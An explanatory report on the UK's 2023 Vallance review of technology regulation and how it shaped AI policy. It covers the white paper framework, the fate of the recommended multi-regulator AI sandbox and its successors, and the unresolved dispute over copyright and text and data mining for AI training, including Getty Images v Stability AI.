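# The Vallance Review of Technology Regulation (2023) and UK AI Regulation

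## What the review recommended and how it fed the white paper

Sir Patrick Vallance's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (March 2023) is a short report on how the United Kingdom should regulate new digital technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, made nine recommendations to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Jeremy Hunt, who accepted all of them in the Budget on 15 March. Two weeks later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which sets out government policy before ministers decide whether to legislate. It proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no AI regulator and, at first, no AI law, and repeatedly cited the Vallance review in support.

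Most of the white paper's design predated the review by eight months, although judging by the dates of the two documents alone, the white paper would look like a product of the review.

### The commission and the people behind it

Hunt announced the review in the Autumn Statement of November 2022, the yearly update on the public finances. The terms of reference, the UK government's *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Project* (2022), gave it the economic purpose of finding ways to regulate that would attract investment and help UK businesses grow in digital technology, life sciences and green industries. Vallance reported to Hunt, and the ministers for business and for digital policy received regular updates. Ministers wanted new products to reach the market safely and ethically as well as fast, but they did not instruct Vallance to assess the dangers of AI.

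Vallance had two advisers with business backgrounds for the digital report. The UK government's *Industry experts appointed to accelerate development of future tech* describes their job as working with industry and finding barriers to innovation. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new public research funder, and had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start technology companies. Priya Lakhani sat on the AI Council, a group of experts that advised the government, and had founded Century Tech, an AI education company, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance review advocates light-touch regulation for emerging technologies*.

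Vallance and Clifford both went on to shape AI policy from inside government. Vallance left the adviser's post in 2023 and later became science minister. On 24 July 2026, he became chair of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services, and Vallance reports directly to Burnham.

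In November 2023, Clifford appeared before MPs as the Prime Minister's representative for that month's AI Safety Summit (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 measures, and in January 2025 became Keir Starmer's adviser on carrying it out, a post the UK government (2025) described as unpaid. He left that June for personal reasons (Nugent, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, 2025). In September 2026 he took a role at Anthropic, the American AI company, and resigned as chair of ARIA after an MP raised a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, let him stay until 6 November to allow time for a handover. He took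 the Anthropic job three and a half years after the review, and it is not evidence about the review's advice.

### The diagnosis, the model and the window

More than ten regulators have digital technologies directly within their remits, and their mandates overlap and sometimes conflict. Vallance called this fragmentation. His example was a satellite launch, for which a company needs one licence from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), another from the communications regulator Ofcom, and possibly an export licence, each with its own application. He named three further obstacles:

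- **Pacing:** technology changes faster than regulators can respond.
- **Skills:** regulators compete with private firms for people who understand AI and data, and often lose.
- **Incentives:** a regulator gets no clear reward for approving something new, and has safety, competition and consumer protection to weigh against it, so it tends towards caution.

Vallance (2023) had listed a fifth obstacle, capacity, in a letter to Hunt a month before the report, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*. Regulators had told him that they struggled to find money and staff for work such as advice services for new firms, and that the medicines regulator's quick response to the pandemic had left it with a backlog in its other work. The March report has no heading for capacity, and Vallance deferred most questions of funding and capacity to later recommendations.

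Vallance recommended varying regulation with the age of a technology. While it is new, the UK should keep its rules flexible and let them differ from other countries', in the hope that others will copy the British approach. As firms scale up, regulators should run experiments such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised, time-limited live tests with some rules relaxed) and learn from them. In the letter, his precedent was the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, which he credited with helping the UK to a lead in financial technology. Once the technology is established, the UK should seek common rules with other countries so that British firms can sell abroad. The reasoning is commercial throughout, since a country can gain by writing the first rules but may lose that advantage if its rules remain unusual. He gave no test for when a technology has passed from one stage to the next, though he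 advised concentrating regulation on applications close to market.

Vallance also wrote that the UK had a "12-to-24-month window" to become one of the top places in the world to build foundational AI companies, because other countries were moving faster to offer clear and friendly rules. Counted from publication, that window would have closed between March 2024 and March 2025. He attributed the figure to "our engagement with industry" but offered no calculation or survey and named no firm.

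Much of the review's case on AI rests on what people told Vallance: that firms wanted a sandbox, that copyright law was unclear, and that time was short. The report has ten footnotes, none of them in the pages on AI, copyright or public data. Vallance also consulted regulators and academics, but on timing he reported the view of industry. Firms are well placed to say which rules delay them, but less so to judge how much regulation the public needs, because they bear its costs while other people suffer much of the harm it prevents. The trade body techUK recalled that the review was done "at speed" with techUK's close involvement, and the heading of its account presented the outcome as a success for its own recommendations.

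### Nine recommendations and what "accepted" meant

Vallance numbered only his four headline recommendations. The numbers 5 to 9 come from *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), which responds to each recommendation in turn.

| No. | Vallance's request | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI sandbox run by several regulators, open within six months | Talks with regulators at once; details to come with the white paper |
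| 2 | A clear position on intellectual property law and generative AI | A code of practice by the summer |
| 3 | More industry access to public data, and more data sharing within the public sector | A government data marketplace by 2025; a study of opening it to industry |
| 4 | A Future of Transport Bill, with parliamentary time from the autumn | Legislation "when parliamentary time allows" |
| 5 | A drone operating standard, better CAA regulation of flights beyond the operator's sight, and use of drones as radio repeaters | Agreement, mostly through work already in progress |
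| 6 | Data protection guidance on AI as a service | Agreement "in principle"; the regulator to decide how |
| 7 | Variable liability limits for satellite operators by June 2023 | A consultation in June 2023; the change itself in early 2024 |
| 8 | A public interest defence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Further work on the merits and risks of reform |
| 9 | No premature regulation of emerging technologies; more expertise in government and regulators | Agreement on the importance of timing |

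The third request was more relevant to AI than its title suggests. Vallance wanted ministers to pick the most pressing problems in 75 public services due for reform and run a competition for ideas from industry, with rapid access to the necessary data. The government accepted the recommendation but did not mention the competition.

The sixth recommendation concerns AI that one company runs and others rent over the internet. Data protection law gives different duties to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. When a model is rented, it can be unclear which role the supplier has. For example, a recruitment agency might send CVs to a supplier's model and get back scores. If the supplier does nothing else with the CVs, it looks like a processor. If it also uses them to improve the model, it has a purpose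 of its own and looks like a controller, with duties to people it has never dealt with. Vallance asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to clarify who counts as a controller or a processor and when a supplier may reuse personal information in this way. The UK government agreed in principle and added that the ICO, as an independent regulator, was best placed to determine how to proceed. This was constitutionally proper, but it meant that ministers had accepted a recommendation addressed to another body, and they set no date for it.

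The gap between the review and the government's reply is wider on the Computer Misuse Act. The Act exposes security researchers to prosecution if they probe a computer without authorisation, even when they mean to warn its owner of a flaw. Vallance recommended a statutory defence for research in the public interest, and wrote that France, Israel and the United States already had one. He described the Home Office as launching a consultation on *how* to deliver the change. But the government replied that the consultation and the work to follow it would help ministers in "considering the merits and potential risks to reform", which reopened the question of whether to make the change at all.

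Reports at the time missed the gaps between what Vallance recommended and what the government promised. SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023), written for technology lawyers, listed the new Computer Misuse Act defence among the recommendations that the government was taking forward, and Computer Weekly reported that the government had accepted the advice "lock, stock and barrel". The government did say that it accepted everything, and it agreed with the direction of most of the recommendations. But it did not promise the Computer Misuse Act defence, commit anyone to the data protection guidance, or adopt Vallance's dates on transport and satellites.

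### How the white paper's framework works

DSIT did not write a legal definition of AI. It described two traits that make AI hard to regulate: adaptivity, meaning that a system learns patterns from data which people may not be able to discern, and autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without a person's continuing control. Regulators were to look at the use of a system and not at the technology. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar chatbot in medical diagnosis. Five principles apply across all sectors:

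- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and resist attack throughout their life, and organisations should keep checking the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and how it reaches decisions, in a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
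- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility at every stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Existing regulators would interpret these principles within their own remits, using the powers and budgets they had. DSIT rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. The principles would not be binding at first. The department expected to give regulators a statutory duty to "have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. Under that duty, a regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could then conclude that its sector needed no action.

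Because regulators could interpret the principles differently, DSIT added central functions, initially housed in government. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for new risks, check whether regulators were interpreting the principles consistently, guide innovators and the public, monitor foreign rules, and evaluate the framework as a whole. The government planned to issue the principles to regulators within six months, encourage the main regulators to publish guidance within a year, and have a first version of every central function running after that. In its 2024 response to the white paper consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government reported that it had set up a central function and begun recruiting a team to assess risks across sectors.

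To show how the parts fit together, DSIT invented a company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software reads application forms and draws up shortlists. Such software may mark down applicants from groups that employers have rarely hired. No single regulator is responsible for it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) deals with discrimination, the ICO with applicants' personal data, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate with recruitment agencies. The government would encourage these bodies to write joint guidance, which might cover what to tell applicants, how to vet a supplier, how to test for bias and how a rejected candidate can object. The company could also adopt published technical standards on transparency and bias.

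If the company ignores the guidance, it breaks the law only if it also breaches the equality or data protection law that already applied to it. The ICO can fine a company for breaching data protection law, but the EHRC cannot fine one for breaching equality law, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) pointed out. The rejected candidate has the same legal remedies as before the white paper. If the company rents its model, existing law also determines how responsibility is divided between it and the supplier; DSIT thought it too soon to intervene. Central government officials would watch for harms that fall outside every regulator's remit and could propose changing a remit to cover them.

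### What the review added

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which led on AI policy before DSIT existed, had published its paper in July 2022, four months before Hunt commissioned Vallance. That paper already contained most of the framework: principles for all sectors (then six), existing regulators to apply them, no statutory footing at first, a focus on uses, the same two traits in place of a definition, and the phrase "pro-innovation". The department planned to publish a white paper in late 2022. Vallance's advice to regulate applications and prefer principles to detailed rules therefore endorsed a choice ministers had already made. His passage on the unequal powers of regulators repeats a paragraph of the 2022 paper almost word for word.

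The main changes between the 2022 paper and the white paper also came from the more than 130 responses DSIT received to the earlier proposals. DSIT attributed the larger central functions to respondents who wanted stronger coordination, and the prospect of a statutory duty to those who doubted that voluntary principles would be enforceable. Vallance had recommended neither. The white paper also reduced the six principles to five by merging safety with security.

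DSIT's wording is a fair guide to what the review added to the white paper. DSIT wrote of "taking forward" Vallance's recommendations on the sandbox and on copyright, but copyright was outside the framework itself. On flexibility, principles and the timing of legislation, it wrote only that its approach was in line with his. The sandbox is the clearest addition because the 2022 paper had not proposed one, though some respondents to that paper had also shown interest in the idea.

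Vallance also supplied urgency, but the white paper did not mention that it came from industry. He had credited the 12-to-24-month window to industry, whereas the white paper referred to a short time frame that his report "identifies". He had also passed on the warning against regulating too early as industry's message before adopting it himself, and DSIT cited it as a point that the review had highlighted. The citations are accurate, but someone who read only the white paper would not know that what looked like the chief scientific adviser's findings had begun as the opinion of the firms concerned. Without the review, the government would very probably have published much the same framework, with less urgency in its opening pages and perhaps without a sandbox.

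## The multi-regulator AI sandbox and what was built

Vallance asked for an AI sandbox, run jointly by several regulators, to open by mid-September 2023, six months after his report. As of December 2026, the UK has no such sandbox. Regulators have opened two services that advise firms on existing rules, and ministers plan a bill that would let them relax those rules.

### How Vallance's sandbox would have worked

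Vallance defined a regulatory sandbox as a live test with "a well-defined relaxation of rules", under closer supervision than usual and "without the risk of fines or liability". He left the detailed design to government and regulators, but the features he suggested add up to a sequence:

1. Regulators advertise the sandbox in the UK and abroad, with clear eligibility criteria and a deadline. They favour technologies close to a major breakthrough, and projects that address a social problem or a field in which the UK could lead. Rejected firms get feedback too.
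2. Each chosen firm tries its product on real consumers for a limited time, with some rules relaxed. Advisers on ethics, privacy and consumer protection take part from an early stage.
3. When the test ends, the regulators make a joint decision on the licences or rules that the product needs.
4. The regulators use the results to reform their rules, consider whether a technical standard could replace a regulation, and share the lessons with firms that did not take part.

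Vallance called the third step a "guaranteed output", meaning a decision, which could still be a refusal. This guarantee might matter more to a small company than the relaxed rules, because the company would no longer risk satisfying one regulator only to have another object. Vallance suggested starting with generative AI and AI medical devices, and asked for money to recruit specialists quickly.

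Vallance did not explain where the power to relax rules would come from. A regulator can often waive rules it wrote itself, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament or promise that a customer who loses money will not sue. He noted that some of his proposals might need legislation, but did not say whether the sandbox was one of them. A new Act would normally take much longer than six months, so his deadline was realistic only for a sandbox that stayed within regulators' existing powers.

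### From sandbox to advice service

In the white paper, DSIT backed the recommendation with £2 million of funding. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state, wrote in the foreword that the sandbox would bring regulators together to help innovators get products to market. She wrote that it would also teach the government how regulation affects new technologies, but she did not mention relaxing any rules.

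Section 3.3.4 of the white paper gave four possible models, one for each combination of single or multiple sectors and single or multiple regulators. A sandbox with one regulator is the easiest to run, but it does little for a firm that has to satisfy two regulators, which was the problem Vallance had set out to solve. Covering several sectors would suit general-purpose products such as chatbots, but it would involve many more regulators. DSIT planned to begin with several regulators in a single sector and to widen the scheme later.

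The AI and Digital Hub opened first, in April 2024, as a year-long pilot by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of the ICO, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Competition and Markets Authority. The DRCF's set-up costs for the Hub began in November 2023, after Vallance's deadline had passed.

The Hub was an advice service, which Vallance had listed among the things that could complement a sandbox. He noted that the DRCF was already piloting such a service for firms that had to deal with several regulators. EY Seren, a consultancy that had studied what innovators needed, designed the Hub. The government had it running about seven months after Vallance's deadline for the sandbox, but did not set up the sandbox itself.

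Any organisation could put a question to the Hub for free if its product used AI or digital technology, was new in some way, offered a public benefit and fell within the remits of at least two of the four regulators. One regulator led the work on each reply, and every regulator involved had to approve the text. The advice was informal and non-binding, and the Hub could not relax any rules.

According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the Hub received 30 applications. It gave nine applicants a full response and 11 partial help. The other ten did not meet the criteria, gave too little information or stopped responding. The Hub also published eight anonymised case studies for other firms to learn from. The DRCF's conclusion called the advice "timely", although the Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks and accepted applicants waited between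 93 and 169 days (roughly 13 to 24 weeks).

Much of the delay came from joint working, which was the purpose of the exercise. The four regulators differed in how much risk they would accept in a written answer, and each had its own procedure for approving one. Some were still writing their policy on the subject they were asked about. The DRCF conceded that "fully cohesive responses" remained an ambition.

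The Hub's pilot cost £1.27 million in total, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped. That is a lot of money for informal letters, even though the total includes setting up the service, marketing and an outside evaluation, and the case studies may also have helped firms that never applied.

The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services evaluated the Hub and found that users understood their legal duties better and felt more confident. One user made the UK its priority market after getting the advice. The evaluators relied on interviews, documents and feedback, so they could show that users valued the Hub but not how they would have fared without it.

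The DRCF concluded that it had started promoting the Hub too late and that few firms had heard of it. Some applicants did not know enough about the law to frame a question, so staff began talking to them early to help them work out what to ask. The evaluators recommended sorting simple queries from complex ones, relaxing the eight-week target and writing in plainer language. They also favoured keeping an improved Hub alongside joint work on particular themes, and the DRCF adopted that plan.

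### One product under both schemes

Suppose a start-up has built an AI investment adviser that often gives good recommendations but cannot explain them. DSIT later cited this as a real obstacle, because a financial adviser who cannot explain a recommendation may not lawfully make it. The product also handles customers' personal data, so it concerns both the FCA and the ICO and could have qualified for the Hub.

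Three to five months after the start-up applied, the Hub would have sent it a letter setting out the duty to explain recommendations and the relevant data protection law, in terms that both regulators had approved. The letter would help founders who did not know about the duty, since they could redesign the product before spending more on it. If they already knew, they would still have a product they could not sell.

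In Vallance's sandbox, the regulators could have let the start-up advise a limited number of real customers for some months with the duty to explain relaxed. They would have compared the results with those of human advisers and then decided together whether to license the product and on what terms. They would also have gained evidence on whether the duty still protects customers or merely keeps out a better service. But some customers would have followed unexplained advice during the trial, and Vallance's phrase about liability leaves unclear whether they could have claimed compensation for losses.

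### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, DSIT returned to the idea of relaxing rules. It observed that most UK sandboxes were advisory and proposed one that would go further. By then the medicines regulator, the MHRA, was running the AI Airlock, where developers of AI medical devices work out with the regulator how the rules should apply to them. One participant, TORTUS, makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. In the Airlock, TORTUS and the MHRA are exploring how the company can keep updating the software without a lengthy approval each time. The Airlock covers one of the two fields Vallance had suggested, though it has a single lead regulator.

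DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence, proposes a sandbox covering the whole economy, with power to modify or disapply legal requirements for a limited time. This power needs an Act of Parliament because a regulator's advice cannot remove a requirement set in legislation. In radiology, for example, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a registered professional to be accountable for each scan and for its interpretation. An AI system cannot register as a professional, so it may flag an abnormality or draft a report but may not interpret a scan alone, however accurate it is.

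Under DSIT's proposal, Parliament would pass an Act allowing ministers to create sandboxes through secondary legislation, which is quicker to make than an Act and gets less scrutiny. Each sandbox would cover one kind of innovation, such as AI in planning assessments, and would change only specified rules. Every participating firm would need a licence setting out its safeguards and limits, and the Lab could stop a trial at any time. If a trial succeeded, ministers might make the change permanent for all firms, again through secondary legislation. Vallance had asked for lessons to feed back into the rules, and this would give ministers a direct way to do that.

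DSIT offered two designs. In one, central government would run a single Lab, advised by a committee of regulators and drawing on the AI Security Institute's knowledge of advanced systems. In the other, a lead regulator would run each sandbox, as part of a consortium when a product crossed sectors. DSIT thought the central design was better for anticipating new products and handling those with uses in many sectors, while the regulator-led design was better for heavily regulated fields that depend on specialist knowledge.

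The Act would list "red lines", meaning laws that are off limits to every sandbox. DSIT intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights such as copyright. Customers would keep their existing rights to redress, which settles a point Vallance had left open.

The red lines are hard to reconcile with DSIT's own examples. The radiation regulations protect patients, and the duty to explain financial advice protects consumers. If the Act barred changes to every safety and consumer rule, the Lab could not run the trials that DSIT used to justify it. If the Act protected only the general aim of safety, ministers could relax a particular safety rule whenever they judged that other safeguards would work as well. That may be a reasonable policy, but it is a much weaker promise than a list of laws that can never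 be modified.

DSIT also expected participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, citing a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). However, sandboxes choose promising applicants, which tend to raise more money anyway, so the difference in investment between participants and other firms would not measure the sandbox's effect.

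### The advisory Lab and the awaited bill

The first version of the Lab to open has none of these powers. The government launched it on 8 June 2026 for legal services, with support from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the ICO. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes a scheme to help innovators navigate existing frameworks and states, "Legal and regulatory requirements will remain the same." The regulators may find unintended barriers in their own rules, but taking part does not count as approval of a product.

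Applications opened on 3 August and, according to Bristol Law Society's *The Advisory AI Growth Lab*, closed on 27 September. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* states that participants get no funding, no safe harbour (protection from enforcement if they follow the advice) and no letters of comfort (written assurances that a regulator does not plan to act). A law firm in the Lab is therefore in much the same legal position as a business that wrote to the Hub, though it may get longer and closer contact with its regulators. But the scheme finally follows the model that DSIT chose to start with in 2023, in which several regulators cover one sector.

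The stronger Lab depends on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026. DSIT had promised to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked about a response that month, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the evidence would inform policy but gave no date.

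The bill's sandbox powers would cover more than AI. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) lists the AI Growth Lab alongside sandboxes for self-navigating ships, medicines and pavement delivery robots. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the powers would be ready to use in 2027. Even if Healey keeps to that timetable, the first trial under relaxed rules will begin more than three years after Vallance's deadline.

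### Who decides, and who carries the risk

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, objected to the review's design on constitutional grounds. He argued that a single sandbox would create a central AI regulator inside the DRCF without anyone acknowledging it. His argument is most plausible for the joint decision, because when regulators disagree about a product, whoever settles the matter makes policy across several fields of law. Ministers had rejected the idea of a central AI regulator in the white paper, and the DRCF is a forum for cooperation, which Vallance wanted for its "convening role".

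The Hub did not bear out the fear, but it barely tested it because it made no binding decisions. Each regulator kept a veto over the text, and applicants waited months for an answer. That suggests any joint sandbox will be slow if every regulator can block a decision, but removing all the vetoes would create a central authority. Under DSIT's central design for the Growth Lab, such an authority would be explicit and have a basis in statute. This answers the charge of concealment but puts ministers in charge of relaxing the rules. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, go further and call for a statutory UK Innovation Office to oversee sandboxes in every sector, because they think many existing regulators struggle with disruptive products.

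The consumer organisation Which? has raised the question of consumer protection. People who use a product in a live trial bear some of the risk, while the firm gains customers and evidence. In reply, the government points to the red lines, close supervision and the right to redress. In the House of Lords on 26 March 2026, Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that no sandbox could modify, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that there would "indeed be safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Redress helps a customer who lost money on bad advice, but it is a poor substitute for a safety rule if the harm is a missed tumour. How well the Lab protects people will depend on which laws the bill exempts from modification.

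The Royal Statistical Society doubts that regulation is the main obstacle and considers skills and data larger barriers. DSIT noted that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence had named regulation as a barrier to adopting AI. But businesses with a complaint about regulation are more likely to respond, and the figure doesn't show how many considered it the largest barrier. The Hub's experience partly supports the Society's view, because several applicants struggled to work out which rules applied to them, a problem that better advice can solve without changing the law. In radiology, however, the law itself forbids the product. DSIT has described a handful of such cases, and the argument for new powers would be stronger if it had published a count of them.

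## Text and data mining: the attempt to settle copyright and AI training

As of December 2026, the UK still lacks the clear policy that Vallance wanted on intellectual property and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, music or code). Ministers tried a voluntary code and then a new copyright exception, but gave up on both. Developers and artists are still arguing over the law that was in force when Vallance wrote.

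### Why training involves copying

Text and data mining (TDM) means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, and UK policy papers treat training AI models as one form of it. Anyone may learn facts or methods from a work, because copyright covers only the author's creative expression. But a computer has to copy a work to analyse it, and copying normally needs the owner's permission.

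The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes where copies arise in AI development. A developer first downloads the works to its own machines. It then removes duplicates, converts the files to a standard form and often compresses them, and any of these steps can produce further copies. A compressed drawing of a cartoon mouse is still a copy if it keeps the shapes that make the mouse original. During training, software feeds the model one example after another and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

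It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies. Google told the government that models store "learned relationships" between pieces of text, not the works themselves. Many rights holders disagree, and models sometimes memorise material that recurs in their training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court took song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. In the UK, however, downloading a work for training already infringes copyright under section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies.

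The main exception is section 29A, which Parliament added in 2014. It allows people who already have lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial and they acknowledge the source where practicable. A university team can therefore mine the journals it subscribes to, but a company building a product for sale cannot. Some developers have also cited section 28A, which covers temporary copies such as those in a browser's cache. Those copies must be transient or incidental and have no independent economic significance, which is hard to show for a training set that a company stores and reuses.

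These rules apply only to copying in the UK. A developer that copies works in the United States is subject to American law, under which AI companies claim "fair use", a defence that courts assess case by case.

### The 2022 exception and Vallance's version of it

In June 2022, the government announced that it would extend the research exception to mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, as the law firm Locke Lord (2022) reported. Under the plan in the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, anyone with lawful access to a work could mine it without further permission. Owners could still charge for access, for instance through a subscription, but could not charge separately for mining or opt out. The creative industries objected strongly, and in February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not proceed.

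Six weeks later, Vallance recommended something very close to the abandoned plan. He wanted the government to work with the AI and creative industries on ways to "enable TDM for any purpose", including mining databases and publicly available copyrighted content. Copyright owners would enforce their rights against a model's output. He also recommended a code of practice and a requirement to label altered images as made or assisted by AI, and he encouraged watermarks to help with attribution. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO) would give AI firms clearer guidance on their legal duties, gather intelligence on systematic infringement and encourage AI tools that help owners enforce their rights.

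Vallance argued that restricting training data would probably put the UK at a disadvantage and hold back its AI development, while allowing mining would attract investment and help companies form and grow. His argument applied "if the government's aim is to promote an innovative AI industry". He accepted that generative AI was a challenge as well as an opportunity for the creative industries, but did not estimate what they might lose or how much investment the UK might gain.

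The proposal's weakness is that it treats input and output separately. Enforcement against output helps a photographer whose picture a model reproduces, but not one who loses commissions to new AI pictures of similar subjects, because copyright does not cover ideas or methods. That photographer could earn something by licensing their pictures for training, but an exception for publicly available work would remove most of the reason to buy a licence.

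### The code of practice

The UK government accepted the recommendation but made licences central again. The IPO would bring AI firms and rights holders together and produce a code of practice by summer 2023. A firm that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a "reasonable licence". Vallance's wording had allowed for licences but had not mentioned them, and he had wanted a simple process for inputs, with enforcement at the output. The government also promised the guidance and enforcement measures he had recommended, and said it might legislate if the two sides could not agree or firms did not adopt the code.

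In February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation, the government announced that the working group would not be able to agree on an effective voluntary code. It did not say which terms had divided the group, but neither side had much reason to compromise. Rights holders could already refuse a licence or set their own price, so a promise to be "reasonable" would only have weakened their position. Large developers could train in the United States without paying and claim fair use. The threat of legislation did little to encourage agreement, because ministers had not said which side a new law would favour, and no bill followed.

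### The opt-out proposal

The Labour government elected in July 2024 reopened the question with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Ministers preferred a new exception that would let developers copy works for mining, for any purpose, if they had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. Owners would opt out by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated crawlers may collect. EU law already had a similar exception. Ministers also proposed that developers disclose more about their training material.

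The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Only 3% supported the opt-out, while 10% wanted no change and 81% wanted copyright strengthened to require a licence in every case. An exception without an opt-out had the least support. Many responses copied or adapted template letters from campaigns, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion, but the objections in the responses still needed answers.

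Rights holders said the opt-out would not protect the people who most needed it. The Creators' Rights Alliance called it "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large bodies of work. A photographer can reserve rights on a personal website but not on every other site that shows the same picture. UK Music objected in principle, saying consent should "be obtained, never assumed". Many rights holders also saw no need for an exception, because developers could already buy licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks.

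AI firms replied that the existing market did not work for everyone. According to techUK, its smaller members struggled to get data at scale. Google thought that tools such as robots.txt could give owners a real choice, and supported a modified opt-out. OpenAI warned that if owners could opt out at any time, each training run would need a fresh legal review. Several developers of large models opposed the proposal because they expected too many owners to opt out, and wanted an exception with no opt-out.

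If few works are opted out, as the creative industries feared, owners trying to sell licences will be "competing with free". If many are, as developers feared, the exception will change little. The UK government concluded that it could not predict which would happen. That is a good reason not to legislate for an opt-out before someone has shown that it works.

### One photo archive under four rules

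Suppose a company in Leeds wants to train a commercial image generator on 200,000 photographs from a picture agency's public website. It would download them to servers in the UK. The agency owns the rights, and its contracts give the photographers a share of any licence fee.

| Rule | What the company may do | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Copy the photographs only with a licence, which the agency may refuse | The agency, at whatever price the two agree, and the photographers through their contracts |
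| The 2022 exception | Copy every photograph that it can lawfully access | Nobody for the mining, though the agency could move the archive behind a paywall and charge for access |
| An opt-out rule | Copy every photograph without a valid reservation, and seek a licence for the rest | The agency and its photographers, but only for the reserved photographs |
| The licensing code | Sign the code and expect a reasonable offer, but not copy without a licence | The agency, at a "reasonable" price that the government never defined, and the photographers through their contracts |

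The agency would probably cope with an opt-out rule, since it controls its website and can reserve its rights over the whole archive at once. A photographer working alone might not manage it. Under all four rules, the agency could still sue if the generator produced a substantial part of one of its photographs.

A university lab could copy the photographs today for non-commercial research if it had lawful access to them. If it later wanted to sell a model trained on them, it would face a dispute over the limits of section 29A. The publisher and data company RELX asked for guidance stating that such a sale requires licences from the copyright owners.

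The Leeds company could also train its model in the United States and bring the finished model to the UK. Under current law, it might then owe no UK licence fees.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, tested part of that route in court when it sued Stability AI, alleging that Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim. The law firm CMS quotes a later court order, which says Getty pursued its training claims "to closing submissions" before abandoning them. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* points out that the judge did not rule on them. The case therefore did not decide whether unlicensed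 commercial training in the UK infringes copyright, although the wording of the Act leaves developers little room to argue that such training is lawful.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in copies that someone else may have made. According to Popple and Acton (2026), Getty argued that Stability imported or distributed an "article", the model, which it knew or had reason to believe was an "infringing copy". An article from abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

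On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model can be an article even though it is not a physical object. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because there was no evidence that it contained any of Getty's photographs. The result might be different for a model that had memorised photographs, but the copyright owner would have to prove that it had.

Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported. If so, a developer that trains abroad on unlicensed work could be liable for bringing the model into the UK, provided it knew or had reason to believe the model was infringing. On 16 December 2025, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*,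 the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. The High Court's interpretation stands unless that court overturns it. All sides want legal certainty, as DLA Piper (2026) observed, but this appeal cannot settle whether training in the UK is lawful, because Getty abandoned its claim about such training.

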